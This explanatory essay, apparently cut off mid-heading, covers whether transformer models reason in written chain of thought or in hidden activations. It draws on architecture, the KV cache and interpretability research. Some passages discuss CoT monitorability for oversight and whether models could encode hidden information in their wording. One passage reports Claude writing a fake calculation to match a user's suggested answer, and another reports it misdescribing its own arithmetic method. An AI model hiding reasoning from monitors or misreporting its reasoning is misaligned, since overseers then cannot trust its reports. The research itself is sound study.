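# Written reasoning steps and hidden computation: where language models hold intermediate results

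## How a transformer stores and passes on intermediate results

A language model is a program that continues text. When a question takes several steps to answer, the model has to keep the result of each step until the next step needs it. It can write the result out as text, called a chain of thought (CoT), and take that text in again as input. It can also hold the result in the numbers it computes on the way to its next word. These numbers never appear in the output, and this unwritten process is called latent computation.

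Researchers disagree about whether a language model reasons mainly in its written text or in its hidden computation. Some treat the text as the model's working memory. Others think most of the work happens in the hidden computation and regard the text as a partial record of it. A third group expects models to stop writing out intermediate steps in words and pass vectors from step to step instead. All three positions rest on facts about the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, especially where it can and cannot send the results it computes.

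### Tokens, layers and attention

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 100,000 entries. It first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at each position accumulates the results of successive layers. These vectors are the model's hidden activations, or hidden state.

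Two things happen inside a layer. Attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network works on each position by itself. For attention, the layer multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices, which training sets and which stay fixed afterwards. The products are a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at position i with the keys at position i and at all earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

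weight(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d )

output(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) × v_j

Here d is the length of a key. Roughly, the query encodes what information is relevant at position i, the key encodes what information is available at position j, and the value is the information that moves from j to i. No position can attend to a later one.

At the top of the stack a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run of the input through all the layers, ending in those probabilities, is a forward pass. The software then picks a token. It either draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable (greedy decoding). It appends the token to the text and runs the model again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the whole loop in one line:

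S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

S_k is the token sequence so far, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". The model runs the same loop for reasoning and for answering. A chain of thought is the intermediate text it generates before the answer.

### The grid

Picture the computation as a grid. Positions in the text run from left to right, one column per token, and layers run from bottom to top. Every cell holds a vector. Write h(i, l) for the vector in column i after layer l, with h(i, 0) for the token's own vector at the bottom. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, give the rule that fills in the cells, here with columns counted from 1:

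h(i, l) = Block_l( h(i, l−1) ; h(1, l−1), …, h(i−1, l−1) )

Each cell depends on the cell directly below it and on the cells to the left of that one, so arrows point either straight up or up and to the right. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same wiring as attention that connects positions only at the same depth. The two descriptions agree because layer 11 at a later position uses the keys and values that layer 11 computed at an earlier position from the output of layer 10.

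If a result first appears in the output of layer 10, only layers 11 and above can use it at later positions. If it first appears in the output of the final layer, no layer can use it, and it affects only the probabilities for the next token. If that token encodes the result, the result becomes part of the input at the next position, where every layer can use it.

This return route can carry little information. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. For comparison, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, list the vector in Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, as 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each. That is 40,960 bits of storage, though the amount of usable information may be smaller.

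The missing arrow, from the top of one column to the bottom of the next, would not delay generation. As Xiong and colleagues note, every layer in the previous column has finished before the first layer of the next column starts. The arrow is left out because of training, when the whole text is available in advance and a transformer can compute a layer for all columns at once. With the arrow, the columns would have to be computed one after another, and training on long texts would lose the parallelism that makes it practical. Several designs from 2026 depart from the standard transformer by adding such an arrow and looking for ways to avoid the slowdown, while looped models do so by running the same layers several times, which makes the column taller.

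The grid shows how long a chain of dependent steps can get. In a model with L layers, a path can climb at most L layers without passing through a sampled token, however many columns it crosses. Each sampled token lets the path start again from the bottom, so with T tokens written before the answer, it can climb up to L × (T + 1) layers in total. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, draw the same grid and conclude that any sufficiently long series of steps in a transformer must pass through the written text at some point.

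The restriction also shows up in trained models. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-hop questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the father of A?". Some failures happened because the model identified A's father in a late layer, with too few layers left to look up the teacher. Feeding the vector from that late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of those failures, because the layers that needed the intermediate result could then use it.

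### A chain of six pointers

Suppose a prompt lists pairs in scrambled order, such as "D leads to E", "A leads to B" and "F leads to G", with the pairs together linking A through G. It asks for the letter six hops along, which is G, and ends with the starting letter, A. Suppose also that the model has four layers, and that each can make one hop by attending to the pair that begins with the current letter and retrieving the second letter.

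If the model must answer immediately, layer 1 turns A into B in the last column of the prompt, and layers 2, 3 and 4 then produce C, D and E. The model has no layers left for the last two hops.

Adding columns does not by itself let the model take more hops. Suppose the model writes a dot before answering. In the new column, layer 4 can read D, which layer 3 produced in the previous column, and take one hop to E. It cannot start from the earlier E, because that came out of the top layer, whose output no layer can read. The same limit applies to every further dot, so the model would still be at E after a hundred dots.

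If the model can instead write one letter per hop, layer 1 finds B, the other three layers carry B to the top, and the model writes "B". That token enters at the bottom of a new column, where layer 1 looks it up and finds C. The process repeats until the model writes "G" as its sixth token. In the table, the first column of letters shows the attempt without writing, and the six columns to its right show the attempt with writing.

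| | No writing | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token out | E (wrong) | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| Layer 4 | E | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| Layer 3 | D | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| Layer 2 | C | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| Layer 1 | B | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| Token in | A | A | B | C | D | E | F |

Here, the number of written letters also records how many hops the model has made, but the model doesn't strictly need to write them all. It could use all four layers for hops, write only "E", and get from E to G in the first two layers of the next column. The text would then show A, E, G, with a single letter covering the first four of the six hops. Both transcripts lead to the right answer, but the shorter one omits steps the model carried out.

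One hop per layer is a toy assumption, but *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for an idealised attention model. The first layer attends to cell 1 and each further layer attends to the cell the previous layer found, so a fixed number of layers follows the same number of pointers. Small trained models behave in a broadly similar way. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and asked questions that chained up to four of them. To find out which layer depended on which intermediate person, they replaced the vector at the last position, one layer at a time, with the vector from a different question, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Swapping the first person lowered this probability most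 in layer 1, swapping the second lowered it most in layers 2 and 3, and swapping later people had the most effect in higher layers. The hops occur in the same order as in the toy example, although they do not line up neatly with single layers, and these models learned the facts in training, whereas the toy model finds them in its prompt.

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) constructed a transformer that follows k pointers in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Following six pointers would therefore take four layers, but the four-layer models they trained did well only on chains of up to four pointers.

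Researchers have also found some of the mechanisms that let a model use intermediate results it has written down. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes "iteration heads", parts of the attention mechanism that emerge with chain of thought and fetch these results from tokens the model has already written.

### What the KV cache adds

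Each new column needs the keys and values of all earlier columns, at every layer. The software stores these in the KV cache to avoid computing them again for every token. For Gemma 3-4B, Qasim and colleagues count 34 layers with four sets of keys and values each, 256 numbers per key or value, and two bytes per number, for a total of 136 kilobytes per token. A conversation of twenty turns fills more than 100 megabytes.

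The token itself holds only 17 bits. People often conclude from this difference that the model has a vast private memory alongside the text, which is only partly right.

With fixed weights, the tokens determine every entry in the cache. The model computes keys and values by multiplying hidden vectors by fixed matrices, and it computes each layer's hidden vectors from the layer below, starting with the vectors it looks up for the tokens. Anyone who has the model and the text can therefore discard the cache and rebuild it. Qasim and colleagues did this with six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache, then repeated the run without it, reprocessing the entire sequence at every step. All 30 tokens matched for all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. Thirty tokens is a short run, but the conclusion depends more on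 the algebra than on the test.

In one of their tests, rebuilding Gemma's keys and values layer by layer with a method that takes less computation reduced its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is about chance. The method caused this apparent counterexample. In 29 of Gemma's 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, and the method did not reproduce the window's position numbering and masking. Reprocessing the whole text had produced the right tokens for Gemma as well. The weights do need to stay fixed, however. If someone changed them halfway through a conversation, or edited the stored vectors, the cache could no longer be reproduced from the tokens alone.

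The cache doesn't lengthen the chain of steps either, because each layer can read only what that same layer stored. In the pointer example without written steps, later columns can recover B, C and D from the cache. E never enters it, because there is no fifth layer to turn the fourth layer's output into a key and a value.

The cache holds intermediate results that the text does not show. B, C and D are stored there as vectors, and later columns can use them even though the model never wrote them down. Levy and colleagues call the token sequence the sole carrier of information from one cycle to the next. That is correct as a statement about information, but a person who reads the tokens may not see everything the next step will use, because computing those vectors from the tokens requires the model's weights.

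### Two meanings of "single forward pass"

Much of the evidence on latent computation consists of findings that a model can do a task "in a single forward pass", a phrase with two meanings.

In the narrow sense, a forward pass computes one column of the grid, which means all the layers at one token position. Each new token requires one such pass when a model generates text with a cache. In the wide sense, a forward pass covers the whole prompt. The model computes all the prompt's columns together before generating anything, a stage called prefilling. For a four-layer model and a 1,000-token prompt, the wide sense covers 4,000 cells and the narrow sense covers four. The longest chain of dependent steps is four layers in both cases. A longer prompt adds more cells, but only writing tokens or adding layers lengthens the chain.

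The extra width can still help a lot. The column that contains "C leads to D" can look up where D leads, if that pair came earlier in the prompt, and store a two-hop jump for any later column that reaches C. Faster schemes for following pointers depend on this kind of preparation. In other cases the earlier columns contribute little. Yao and colleagues define implicit reasoning in the wide sense, as solving a multi-hop task in a single forward pass without chain of thought. But when they searched the hidden vectors for the intermediate people, only the last position before the answer consistently contained all of them, so the two senses nearly coincide for their task.

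Experiments that forbid intermediate text, usually labelled "no-CoT", test the wide sense. The model processes the prompt and must begin its answer immediately. If the answer is several tokens long, the model still makes more than one pass, because each answer token goes back in at the bottom of the grid.

### From scratchpads to trained reasoning

Researchers had models write out intermediate steps to get around the fixed number of layers before the current reasoning models existed. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) argued that transformers did badly at arithmetic and at predicting a program's output partly because they had to answer in one forward pass, with the same number of layers for easy and hard problems. Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before answering. One advantage they listed was that the model no longer had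 to keep all its intermediate state in activations. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with one improved as they got larger. On small synthetic Python programs, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. With only 374 human-written programming problems to learn from, however, the scratchpad model scored 5% and the direct model 10%, and the scratchpad model did better only after training on additional traces.

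Within about two months, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that very large models did not need this kind of training. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

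Developers next trained the chain itself by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, which the company had trained this way at large scale to use its chain of thought productively. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which learned without any human-written reasoning to imitate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), fixed rules rewarded only correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began training the successor model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language.

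## The view that written tokens are the model's working memory

A transformer can get a result from its top layer back to its lower layers only by writing a token, so some researchers conclude that the written tokens are the model's working memory. On this view, the layers calculate a little at a time, and the chain of thought holds the results needed for the next step. Someone can hold this view without believing that the chain of thought truthfully describes how the model reached its answer, and the most detailed defence of the view includes an argument against that belief.

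### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues make that defence in an account they call State over Tokens. In computing, the state of a process is the information it needs to continue. For someone adding a column of figures, the state is the running total and their place in the column.

One analogy for this view is a person solving a maths problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, their memory returns to what it was when they walked in, and before each reset they may add one word to the board. They can still solve a long problem if they write down partial results to use later. The ten seconds represent the model's fixed number of layers, and the reset represents the fact that activations belong to a single cycle of computation.

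Taken literally, the reset leaves out what the KV cache preserves. Levy and colleagues correct for this in a plain-language version of the paper by having you re-read the board from the start before each ten-second period and redo the mental work that led to each word. Everything you recover this way still comes from the board.

Levy and colleagues therefore object to two familiar names. "Scratchpad" suggests the paper a person uses to supplement their memory, but a model has no separate memory between cycles to supplement. "Chain of thought" suggests that the text contains all the reasoning, but it only needs to contain what the next cycle requires. They prefer "reasoning tokens", and use "reasoning text" for the same tokens as a person reads them in English.

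A state also differs from a log of what happened, because it only has to support what happens next, and quite different computations can leave the same state behind. Suppose the problem on the board is to find the ninth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The board ends up with 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. You needed the earlier numbers to reach 34, but none of the additions are on the board. You could also have worked out two numbers in each cycle and written only the second, which would have left gaps like those in the pointer-following transcript that read A, E, G.

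Now suppose the board reads 11, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 23, 31, 44 because you add ten to each number before writing it and subtract ten after reading it. An onlooker sees a list of wrong numbers, but you still get 34. So a model may need its written tokens to reach an answer even if they don't explain how it got there. The tokens may leave out most of the work, and they may not mean what they appear to mean.

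Levy and colleagues doubt that one text can easily both hold the model's working state and explain its reasoning to a reader. The best state for the next cycle might be redundant or unreadable, and a tidy English narrative might omit something the model needs. Developers train the final answer to make sense to a user, but when they reward only that answer, the tokens before it can take any form that helps produce it. R1-Zero's mixture of languages is consistent with this.

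If the tokens carry state, models that write at length should do much better on tasks that mostly require keeping track of things. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. One was trained to follow instructions and the other to reason in writing before answering. The study also tested both versions of a sister model in which attention is supplemented by recurrent layers, which carry a running summary along the text. In one task, the models had to track variables through a series of swaps and then name the planet that one variable picked out in a table. Both instruction-following models stayed near chance at every level of difficulty, while both reasoning models got about 95% to 97% right with four table rows and four swaps. By 32 rows and 32 swaps, the reasoning models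 were increasingly using up their token budget before answering. Across the study, most such failures were repetitive loops.

The recurrent layers could not replace writing on this task, which fits the working-memory view. But the two versions differ in training as well as in how much they write, and Rawat and colleagues describe their test of State over Tokens as indirect.

### Why long problems need written steps

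Korbak and colleagues reach a similar position based on the transformer's architecture. They argue that sophisticated planning needs working memory, meaning a store for intermediate results that further reasoning can use. For a long enough series of dependent steps, only the text can serve as that store.

The path length from the previous section turns this into a rough minimum. If a task needs D layers of computation one after another, and the model has L layers and writes T tokens before answering, then L × (T + 1) must be at least D, which gives

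T ≥ D/L − 1

A four-layer model that computes one hop per layer needs to write at least one intermediate token to follow six hops, as in the transcript A, E, G. For a hundred hops, it needs to write at least 24.

D must be the depth of the shortest method the model can carry out, which can be much less than the number of steps a person would take. The construction by Sanford and colleagues follows a hundred pointers in eight layers, so an eight-layer model that had learned it could answer without writing out any steps. Nobody can determine D just by looking at an ordinary maths problem, so although the argument establishes that each model has a threshold, we don't know from it which real tasks exceed that threshold.

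The argument also gives a number of tokens but doesn't specify what they contain. Korbak and colleagues add a second claim to it and call the two together the "externalized reasoning property": on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about current models and could stop being true.

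Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of writing out reasoning from a model's propensity to do so. A model may write out steps for a problem it could have solved without them, and in that case the necessity argument gives no reason to think that the answer depended on the text. Even on a hard problem, some of the relevant reasoning can stay in the activations. Korbak and colleagues also expect fewer tasks to require writing as models do more in their activations, and they note that architectures that reason in vectors might not need to write anything.

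Necessity matters so much to them because they want to monitor models for signs of misbehaviour, and a model can't leave out a step it has to write. Their description of training also supports the working-memory view. When nobody grades the chain of thought directly, reinforcement learning treats it much as it treats activations, shaping it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. This is less true where developers do grade the text, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for staying in one language.

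### Tokens as program variables

A variable in a computer program is a named place that holds a value. Later instructions read that value, so changing it changes their results. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether written steps behave this way. They used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and trained it separately for each task and problem size, usually on 90,000 examples.

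The first task was long multiplication, with the steps written out as taught in school: multiply digit by digit, note the carries, and add the partial products. In the second, the model had to find the largest total along any path through a grid of numbers from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The standard dynamic programming solution fills in a second grid with the best total for reaching each cell, which is the cell's own number plus the larger of the best totals above it and to its left.

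Models trained to answer directly began to lose accuracy when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With written steps, accuracy was nearly perfect. Direct answers also failed on the larger grids.

Zhu and colleagues then deleted the words from the multiplication steps, so that "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1" became "7*2 4 1". Models trained on these bare strings did about as well as those trained on the full text, and sometimes better, so only the stored results mattered for this task.

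Next they had the model replace the digits for each small multiplication with a single vector, which had ten slots for the digit and ten for the carry, with one slot in each group switched on. Accuracy barely changed, and on five-digit multiplication it rose slightly. However, the model still wrote the partial products in ordinary digits. On the grid task, each vector had to hold a whole running total, and accuracy on four-by-five grids fell by 9%.

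None of this proves that the model uses the values it has stored. To test that, Zhu and colleagues took a chain the model had written for a four-digit multiplication, replaced one number with another of the same length, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In working out 8493 × 7, they changed the first carry from 2 to 4. If the model uses the written carry, the tens digit should go up by two, and the model did write 59471 instead of the correct 59451.

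Out of 9,999 such changes, 7,383 (74%) led to the result that the altered number implied. The success rate on the grid task was higher. Many of the 2,616 failures are weak evidence of whether the model used the stored value. In 767 cases, for instance, it added up the partial products wrongly. The 1,291 shortcuts, mostly in multiplications by 0 or 1, are more informative. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carry in 7967 × 1000 from 0 to 9, the next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the product as 7967000. It had apparently copied the number from the question and appended zeros. Another 496 failures, in which the partial product disagreed with the digits above it, may have a similar cause. The model therefore bypassed its written values in about 13% to 18% of all trials, depending on how many of those 496 are counted.

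In their last experiment, Zhu and colleagues looked for a limit on how much computation the model could do between one stored value and the next. On five-by-five grids, they merged neighbouring totals so that the model produced nine vectors instead of 25. Getting from one vector to the next could then take three rounds of comparing and adding instead of one. The model still handled totals of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger ones fell almost to zero. Simple classifiers trained to read the next value from the hidden activations failed on the early layers and improved sharply around layer 20, with or without merging. These results are roughly what the necessity argument predicts, since a fixed stack of layers can do only so much computation before it must output a result.

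These results come from one small model on two artificial tasks, and the model had been trained on the written procedure tens of thousands of times. Shortcuts can be far more common elsewhere. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) found that when the much larger Qwen3-235B traced a short program, its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched an edited trace only 17% of the time, probably because it could compute the answer directly from the program.

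### Whether the words mean the same to the model

The add-ten code suggests that a reader could misinterpret the model's written working memory. A sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve the model as a marker for something unrelated to reconsidering. Levy and colleagues raise this objection. Korbak and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but argue that pretraining on human text gives models a strong "natural language prior", so that they use words in a chain of thought much as people do. Levy and colleagues consider a similar hypothesis, that an elaborate code would go against the training data or require extra computation, but they leave the question open.

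One way to test whether a model hides information in the wording of its reasoning is to paraphrase the text. The post *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes an experiment with 10,000 correct maths solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A second model paraphrased the solutions, and the experimenters trained Claude's base model to reason in the paraphrased style. If the original wording had carried hidden information, such as one bit in the choice between bullets and numbers, this training should have produced a weaker model. The resulting model scored very close to one trained on the originals on the MATH benchmark.

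Paraphrasing may leave some patterns intact. In the comments, the author guesses that it broke at least a fifth of any link between phrasing and content, and estimates from this that a code in the phrasing could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The author calls the estimate a rough sketch, and it doesn't cover a code in the meanings of the words, which a good paraphrase would preserve.

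Rewording a chain of thought midway, without retraining the model, does lower accuracy. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open models in seven ways, including inserting false facts and unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. The models usually recovered, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy the most consistently, even though it kept the content. The paraphrases had removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait". About 15% of sentences in untouched chains expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased part and 8% in what the models wrote next. Wording evidently matters beyond the results it records. But this is weak evidence for a private code, because an English speaker would also expect a text that expresses less doubt to lead to less checking.

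In another test, von Recum and colleagues interrupted a reasoning chain 30% of the way through and had a different model finish it. QwQ-32B was the strongest of the three models involved. On 97% of problems, it usually reached the right answer when it took over from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 99% when it continued its own work. This could mean that the models share a language, or that QwQ started again from the question. The small model gained only about two points from continuing QwQ's text, so it could make little use of whatever QwQ had stored there by that point.

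### What the view predicts

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues for the rival view that reasoning takes place mainly in the hidden activations, and gives predictions that distinguish the two views. If reasoning takes place mainly in the text, changing the text should be the most effective way to change the answer, and the answer shouldn't be fixed before the model has written the steps that lead to it. If it takes place mainly in the activations, the answer will often be fixed earlier, and changing the activations should change the answer even when the model writes no reasoning steps.

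Wang's strict test holds the amount of computation fixed and changes the content of one relevant step. The answer should follow the change, and the same amount of computation without that content should work less well. Experiments with meaningless filler tokens bear directly on the second requirement. Most studies fail the test because they add text and computation at the same time. Altering the carries comes close to meeting the first requirement, since each replacement had as many digits as the original, but only for a model trained heavily on the procedure.

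Wang has in mind a version of the view in which the text serves as working memory through its English meaning. State over Tokens makes a weaker claim. It predicts that changing the tokens can alter what follows, and it allows that this might happen even when the change preserves the English meaning.

The necessity argument also predicts that, past some serial depth, a standard transformer that isn't allowed to write out steps will fail however much information its activations hold, and that the number of tokens it needs will grow with the depth of the problem. Those who locate reasoning in the activations can accept this limit but deny that most problems given to models come near it. Those who expect vectors to replace words agree that a model must pass results back to its lower layers, but deny that it must pass them as tokens. Zhu and colleagues' work with vectors gives them some support,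 because the multiplication model did just as well when it stored its digits and carries in a form no reader would recognise.

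## The view that the reasoning happens in the hidden activations

Everyone in this debate accepts that some of the work happens in the hidden activations before any word of it appears, because a model produces every written step by running its layers. Wang defends the stronger claim that the intermediate results that determine the answer are mostly in those activations. Wang spends much of the position paper explaining why the existing evidence is so hard to interpret.

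### Three explanations for the same improvement

Writing out steps could help because of what the steps contain, because it changes the hidden states, or because it gives the model more passes through its layers. Wang labels the content of the written steps S, the trajectory of hidden states Z, and the amount of serial computation B. Z includes only the hidden states that carry intermediate results for the task. These can extend over many layers and positions, and there may be no words for them.

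| Hypothesis | What mainly produces the answer | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hidden states (Z) | A targeted change to the hidden states alters the answer, and an untargeted change of the same cost does not |
| H2 | Written content (S) | Changing a relevant step alters the answer, and equally long text without that content does not help as much |
| H0 | Amount of computation (B) | Extra computation of any kind recovers most of the improvement |

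To tell these apart, Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions. Two are the test of written content from the previous section and its control. Two change the hidden states, one with a targeted intervention and the other with a sham intervention that uses the same amount of compute. One only adds computation, and one is a baseline. The experiment should also measure when the model settles on its answer, because final accuracy alone may not separate H1 from H2.

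Wang reads the existing research as favouring H1, but only as a default. H2 has trouble explaining chains of thought that misreport how a model reached its answer. H0 explains why more computation helps, but not why it matters which hidden features an experimenter alters.

The paper also compares the best text-based, hidden-state and compute-only methods on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using equal compute. Hidden-state methods won by 1.9 percentage points on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. Text-based methods won by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, and compute-only methods won by 3.4 points on competition-style maths. In a more direct test on GSM8K, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant hidden states left accuracy 4.9 points higher than doing the reverse. On HotpotQA, it left accuracy 1.9 points lower.

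The margins are small, and Wang's set-up partly determined the winners. The HotpotQA condition made success depend on a written search plan, and the maths condition included a verifier and a search over candidate answers. So the results support H1 as a default only if most problems resemble GSM8K, where the model doesn't have to use the text it writes.

### Finding an unwritten step and changing it

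*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) provides better direct evidence by tracing individual computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others. The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates Claude, so they used the graph to form hypotheses and tested these by altering the features in Claude itself.

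Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes naming a capital city. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin".

Dallas and Texas occur together so often that the Texas feature might come on without affecting the answer, while the model completes a memorised phrase. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but Claude answered "Sacramento". They had changed only the internal representation of the state, so that change must have caused the new answer. Sacramento is the capital of California, so later layers must have been applying "capital of" to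 whichever state was represented, which an association between Dallas and Austin alone could not explain.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the name-a-capital features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the name-a-capital features led Claude to give completions that were not capitals.

The swap evidence has two limitations. Some swaps needed an unusually strong intervention, mainly when the new entity was not a US state, and a strong enough intervention may put a model into a condition that no ordinary prompt would produce. Claude can take the two-step route, but the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and we can't tell from the swap how much each route contributes when the model runs without intervention.

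Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes in parallel. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other looks only at the final digits and uses what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. This shows that a model's description of its method can be wrong. But Claude gave the description after answering, so the example isn't evidence that a chain of thought written before an answer has no effect on it.

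The final-digit features were also active in text without a plus sign. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, one of them helped to predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the founding date Claude used for the journal. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Claude also completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27 without writing the intermediate result, 9. The graph suggests that the features for 4 + 5 push towards writing "9", while others that mark an unfinished expression pass the 9 on to the multiplication.

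In rhyming verse, a hidden result can last for several tokens. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They influenced the choice of "like" as well as the rhyme, and suppressing "rabbit" made Claude write a different line ending in "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The planned word is held in the column for the line break, and attention can carry it to later columns. Someone reading the half-written line could not have seen that the model had already picked its ending. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their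 method may have missed some.

A hidden result can also shape written reasoning that appears to lead to it. In one prompt, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. The graph indicated that it divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. On a comparable problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the features matched the written calculation, and Claude got the root right whatever the user suggested.

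These hidden results seem less tied to particular words than written ones. Prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small" activated many of the same features. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic describes this as a shared abstract space where thinking can happen before the model translates it into a language.

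Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples because the method had worked on them. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what the model does. The examples show that unwritten intermediate steps exist, but not how common they are.

### Two facts in one pass

Researchers have studied reasoning in the hidden activations mostly through two-step factual recall. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother's name. The intermediate item that the prompt does not name, here Stevie Wonder, is called the bridge entity.

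Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested LLaMA 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 45,595 such prompts. They took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the model's final matrix to it early, which gives each possible next word a score. Changing the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" should raise the score for Stevie Wonder. Changes of this kind had the expected effect about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers then altered the vector to raise that score further. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's predictions closer to those it makes when the prompt names Stevie Wonder outright. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance.

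This evidence is modest on average, but its strength varied greatly with the type of question. For up to 23% of types, the full pattern appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but not at using it. Models can also reach right answers through shortcuts, such as linking the first item directly to the last. Pan and colleagues cite later work in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed the questions that models could answer this way.

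In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which the two results appear. They first discarded prompts that a model could still answer with part of the question removed, for example when "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" was shortened to "the spouse of Imagine". To read a hidden vector, they inserted it into another prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and let the model continue with a description of its own. If the model described John Lennon, they took the vector to encode him.

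Across six models, this method found the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that describes it in 41% to 78% of cases. The entity appeared early, first at around layer 8 of 40 on average when LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, and the final answer appeared at the last position around layer 17. Cutting the attention between the two positions often changed the output, so the model was using the bridge entity.

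### When the bridge arrives too late

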